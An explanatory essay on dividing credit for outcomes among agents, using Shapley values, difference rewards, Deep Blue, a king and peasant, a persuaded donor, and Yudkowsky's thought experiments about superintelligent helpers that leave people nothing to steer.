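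An exact calculation would require knowing what each forecaster would have predicted after seeing every possible selection of the others' forecasts. People can't forget forecasts they have already seen, but Sempere notes that software can, so a team of AI agents is easier to score this way. Someone can restart the team with different members missing and record what each group achieves. But each added agent doubles the number of possible groups, so three agents form 8 groups, including the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. The usual shortcut is to add the agents in several random orders and average each agent's contribution over those orders.

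Researchers who train agents in teams can use Shapley values in place of difference rewards. When drones A and B both photograph the lighthouse and C photographs the harbour, the difference rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley values are ½, ½ and 1, so A and B share the credit for the lighthouse picture and the values add up to the team's reward of 2.

Training agents on their Shapley values, however, can produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a picture of the lighthouse is worth 3 and one of the quarry is worth 1, and B is already going to the lighthouse. If A goes there too, their pictures are together worth 3 to the team, and A's Shapley value is 1.5. If A goes to the quarry, the two pictures are worth 4, but A's Shapley value is only 1. An agent that learned to maximize its Shapley value would duplicate B's work, just as a fifth rescuer rewarded with an equal share would go to a platform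 that needs only four. An agent trained on the difference reward would go to the quarry, because a picture of it adds 1 to the team's total and a second picture of the lighthouse adds nothing.

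## Credit when one agent builds, directs or helps another

The four organizations, the rescuers and the drones worked side by side. An agent can instead contribute only through another agent, by building a machine, giving an order or asking for a favour.

### One program, many games

Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but the machine had to do its own work in every game. Suppose each win is worth 10 bits relative to some weaker program. If Deep Blue wins a hundred games, and the weaker program's results are independent from game to game, the scores add up to 1,000 bits.

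The programmers chose a program rather than individual moves. If one in a billion of the programs they could have written would win all hundred games, their choice is worth about 30 bits. Another hundred games would add little, because a program that wins the first hundred will probably win the next hundred too. The two scores differ because they measure the same wins against different baselines, so adding them would count those wins twice.

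In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes the second calculation as moving the measurement up a level, from how rare good solutions are to how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches for them. People often judge achievements at this level. He says that when they see an obvious program for solving many problems, all its solutions together impress them no more than the writing of the program.

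A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* thought it odd that a machine could seem to get stronger just by running again. If a puzzle has eight equally likely states and a machine always reaches the best one, it scores 3 bits after one attempt and 6 bits after two. The reader proposed calling this total the optimization *exerted* and defining the machine's *power* as its expected score per attempt. A few attempts can give a poor estimate of that power. For example, a machine that normally reaches the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 has a power of almost 3 bits, but if it is unlucky and reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, it averages 2.33 bits.

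Deep Blue did some of the optimizing itself, even though it followed its programmers' instructions. The programmers couldn't have found its moves themselves, since they played chess far worse than it did and didn't know which positions would arise. In the same discussion, one participant regarded a program that provably plays perfect checkers as the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, and thought it irrelevant that the program's moves were fully determined.

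Deep Blue also needed an operator to move its pieces. Without one, it would have lost on time, so the with-and-without test gives the operator credit for the whole win. But anyone else who copied the moves from the screen would have produced the same game, so the operator's contribution is zero if we compare him with a replacement.

A car doesn't search for anything, so all the credit for optimization goes to its makers. Yudkowsky says we can call a Toyota Corolla optimized if we know what people want and how well the car helps them get it, even though few people value the car for its own sake. Building a second Corolla from the same plans takes almost no new design work, though the factory still has to assemble the parts.

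When the friend drives a Corolla to the airport, the car's engineers have made all eight districts easy to reach, but they knew nothing about his flight. The trip may have depended on their work, but the 3 bits needed to pick the airport out of the eight districts come from the friend.

### The king and the peasant

One commenter answered Hanson's question about wealth and political power by calling wealth "just a way of outsourcing intelligence". A rich person can buy an iPhone that clever engineers have designed, rather than design a phone themselves.

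Armstrong points out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search algorithm running across the whole internet has more optimization power than a much better program running on Colossus, a codebreaking computer from the Second World War. He doesn't see this as a flaw, because he wants the score to reflect a system's actual position.

Knowledge can have the same effect as rank. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has more optimization power than Einstein because he can think of something useful to do that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

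The king's score includes the work of everyone who obeys him, so it doesn't tell us how much he contributed himself. Suppose he wants a bridge in one particular valley out of eight, and only one in 1,024 possible designs would stand. He names the valley, and the brilliant peasant finds a design that works:

| Who makes the choices | Chance of a sound bridge in the right valley | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
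| Valley and design both random | 1/8,192 | 0 |
| King names the valley, design random | 1/1,024 | 3 |
| Valley random, peasant finds the design | 1/8 | 10 |
| King names the valley, peasant finds the design | 1 | 13 |

The king, who chose the end, adds 3 bits, and the peasant, who found the means, adds 10. Each adds the same amount whether or not the other takes part, so the credit divides neatly between them, with most of it going to the peasant.

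This assumes that the peasant could build a bridge without the king. If only the king can provide the stone and the workers, the peasant achieves nothing alone. Removing the king now reduces the total by 13 bits and removing the peasant reduces it by 10, so the king's Shapley value is 8 and the peasant's is 5. If a second peasant could also have found the design, removing the first changes nothing, while removing the king still reduces the total by 13. The king's credit has grown because nobody can replace him, not because he has worked anything out.

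The peasant's wages wouldn't settle how much credit he deserves, because they too would fall if there were a second peasant. Yudkowsky also objects to using market prices to measure what minds produce, since investors would still have to work out what things are worth, and the prices would be wrong if they judged foolishly.

An agent can give an order without choosing its goal. We can tell who chose the valley by asking whose change of mind would have moved the bridge. If the king had wanted another valley, the peasant would have built there. But suppose the king always names whichever valley his adviser recommends. The bridge then goes wherever the adviser wants it, so the adviser should get the 3 bits, even though the king gives the order.

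Someone who buys an iPhone is in a different position from the king. The engineers designed the phone before he paid for it and would have done so without him. If he picks the phone that suits him best from 32 models, he contributes 5 bits. The engineers' work increases what he can achieve, but he gets no credit for the design. So the remark about outsourcing seems right about many of the ways wealth adds to optimization power, but it doesn't show that the buyer deserves credit for the intelligence he buys.

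### Two people who caused one donation

Suppose Nora persuades Omar to give $100 to charity. He wouldn't have given anything if she hadn't asked, and there would have been no donation without him, so each can truthfully claim to have caused $100 of donations. As with the four organizations, the claims add up to more than the total. If they want shares that add up to $100, they can use Shapley values, which credit each of them with $50.

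Nora should still count the full $100 when she decides how to spend her time. Suppose she could instead work for an hour and donate the $60 she earns. If she credited herself with only half of Omar's donation, she would go to work, and the charity would get $40 less.

But she must also consider what Omar would have done otherwise. If there was a 30% chance that he would have given the $100 anyway, her expected contribution is $70. If he would certainly have given it to a charity half as effective, she has done as much good as a $50 donation to the better charity.

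Organizations that help raise the same money can mislead donors if each claims the full amount. Suppose a charity spends $1,000 persuading someone to start a second charity, which spends another $1,000 and persuades ten people to give $1,000 each. Each charity can report that it raised $10,000 by spending $1,000, but together they spent $2,000, so they raised $5 per dollar spent, not $10. And if the second charity's $1,000 would otherwise have gone directly to good causes, the first charity added only $9,000.

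Credit can extend back through a long chain of influence. The philosopher Peter Singer stopped eating meat after lunch with a vegetarian fellow student, and his writing later persuaded many other people to do the same. If Singer would never have changed his diet otherwise, the student can claim credit for all of those people's changes in diet, and so can whoever persuaded the student.

Courts face a similar problem when they decide who is liable for a harm. An act is a "but-for" cause of a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it, but courts generally hold people liable only if the harm was also a reasonably foreseeable result of what they did. Steering an outcome seems to require more than being able to foresee it. The student affected Singer's readers, but he wasn't trying to reach them, and he wouldn't have acted differently if they had needed a different argument.

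Nora did aim at the donation, but how much she steered depends on how Omar would have responded to other requests. If he would have given to whichever of eight charities she named, she chose where the money went, which is 3 bits of steering. If he had already picked a charity and only needed a reminder, she affected whether he gave but not who received the money.

### Help that leaves nothing to decide

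Nora's influence over Omar is limited because he can refuse her and she can't foresee everything he will do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks what would happen to people if their helper were far more intelligent.

Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering your future in roughly the direction you want it to go. A human helper can't exploit every connection between your actions and their results, so there is always something left for you to do, but a superintelligent helper might leave nothing. He worries that good outcomes would no longer depend on your choices, and that you might stop trying because you trusted the helper to step in. He compares this to parents giving a child a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, though he notes that not every such child loses the will to work.

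Yudkowsky objects to having the helper pretend to be less reliable than it is, because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do. He would also rather change people's surroundings than alter their minds to stop help from making them relax.

He then imagines an AI that wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money. On the other, you didn't steer your future at all, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had been someone who would do nothing.

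A second AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to earn:

| What you would earn yourself | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The second AI gives far more help, but every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to your total. With the first AI, your work doesn't change your total unless you would earn more than a million dollars.

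The two views differ in what they hold fixed, as in the case of the dictator's bodyguards. If we change only your work and leave the gift at $250, you end up with $250, so the money depended on what you did. If we change the kind of person you are, the AI's prediction changes, and so does the gift. Yudkowsky connects the second view with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave behind a second box with a smaller, certain sum. People who take only the closed box reason as if their decision also settled what the predictor did earlier.

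Both views seem correct about different things. Your work produced the $999,750, but your willingness to work had no effect on how much you ended up with. Someone who wants to know what life with such a helper would be like should care about the second fact, because it holds however he chooses to live.

However, the second view has the strange consequence that your preference depends on how the AI reached its decision, and not only on what it did or how things turned out. Suppose an AI predicts what you will earn and gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. It does the same thing as the AI that gives everyone a million, and you end up with the same amount, but your total is now fixed in advance. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. He wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, but he does care about living his own life. And an AI that wasn't trying to bring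 him up to a particular total probably wouldn't have given him exactly $250.

One commenter suggested, more simply, that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. Another added that the difference in the final results should be proportional to the difference in your actions. This explains why the two identical gifts of $1,000,000 are not equivalent, without requiring us to know anything else about how the AI thinks.

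Other commenters defended the first view. One would ask how much you would have earned if there had been no AI, which makes its contribution $250. Another argued that your future still depends heavily on you, because you can earn a fortune or receive one and live in idleness. He doubted that anyone who didn't care which of these happened would care how the AI decided on its gift. This is a fair criticism of looking only at the total, because the AI has fixed how much money you have but not how you spend your days.

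Toby Ord asked how a life could be more or less fun if the person's brain state were exactly the same. The answer was that "fun" here means what makes a life worth living, which can depend on facts outside the brain. For example, it matters whether the person you love is real or a puppet with no feelings, even if you can't tell the difference.

### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy comes from the law. He learned that courts follow old decisions mainly to make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. A judge doesn't have to find the best outcome for each person, since people can pursue their own aims within the rules.

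A powerful AI could help in the same way, by giving people a world with better rules and then leaving them alone. Yudkowsky compares such rules to gravity. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so instead of praying to it to spare an aeroplane, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that can fly.

The rules must therefore be simple enough for people to understand. Someone who can't tell which action leads to which result affects the future without being able to steer it. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems are too complex for this, because nobody can know all the regulations. He suggests a constitutional limit on the law's length, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

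One commenter objected that laws can't be both easy to understand and free of ambiguity. Short rules leave unclear cases that someone has to decide. Another complained that a court can't correct its mistakes without becoming less predictable. Yudkowsky's remedy has the same drawback, since an AI that keeps the rules stable will sometimes have to let a person suffer when an exception would have helped.

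Another reader doubted that better rules could be simple. The rule "people don't die in accidents" is short, but applying it would require a mind that can recognize people and accidents. Living under such a mind might be more confusing than living under a humanlike ruler. The reply was that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. Judges also think in complicated ways, yet people can often predict their decisions because human minds work alike. An AI that understood people well could choose rules that people would find just as easy to predict.

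One commenter said he would lose all motivation to work if he knew someone had made the world easier for him. He wanted fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme an AI had designed, but he also wanted to be able to leave for somewhere easier when life became too hard. Better rules could allow for such a refuge, but people would still be living in a world that someone had designed.

Stable rules also don't guarantee that your future depends on you. Suppose the AI can foresee how everyone would live under each of a million sets of rules, and it picks the set under which you will earn $1,999,750. You can understand these rules and use them to get rich, but if you had been lazier, the AI would have chosen a different set and you would have earned the same amount. To avoid this, the AI has to choose the rules without fitting them to what it expects you to do.
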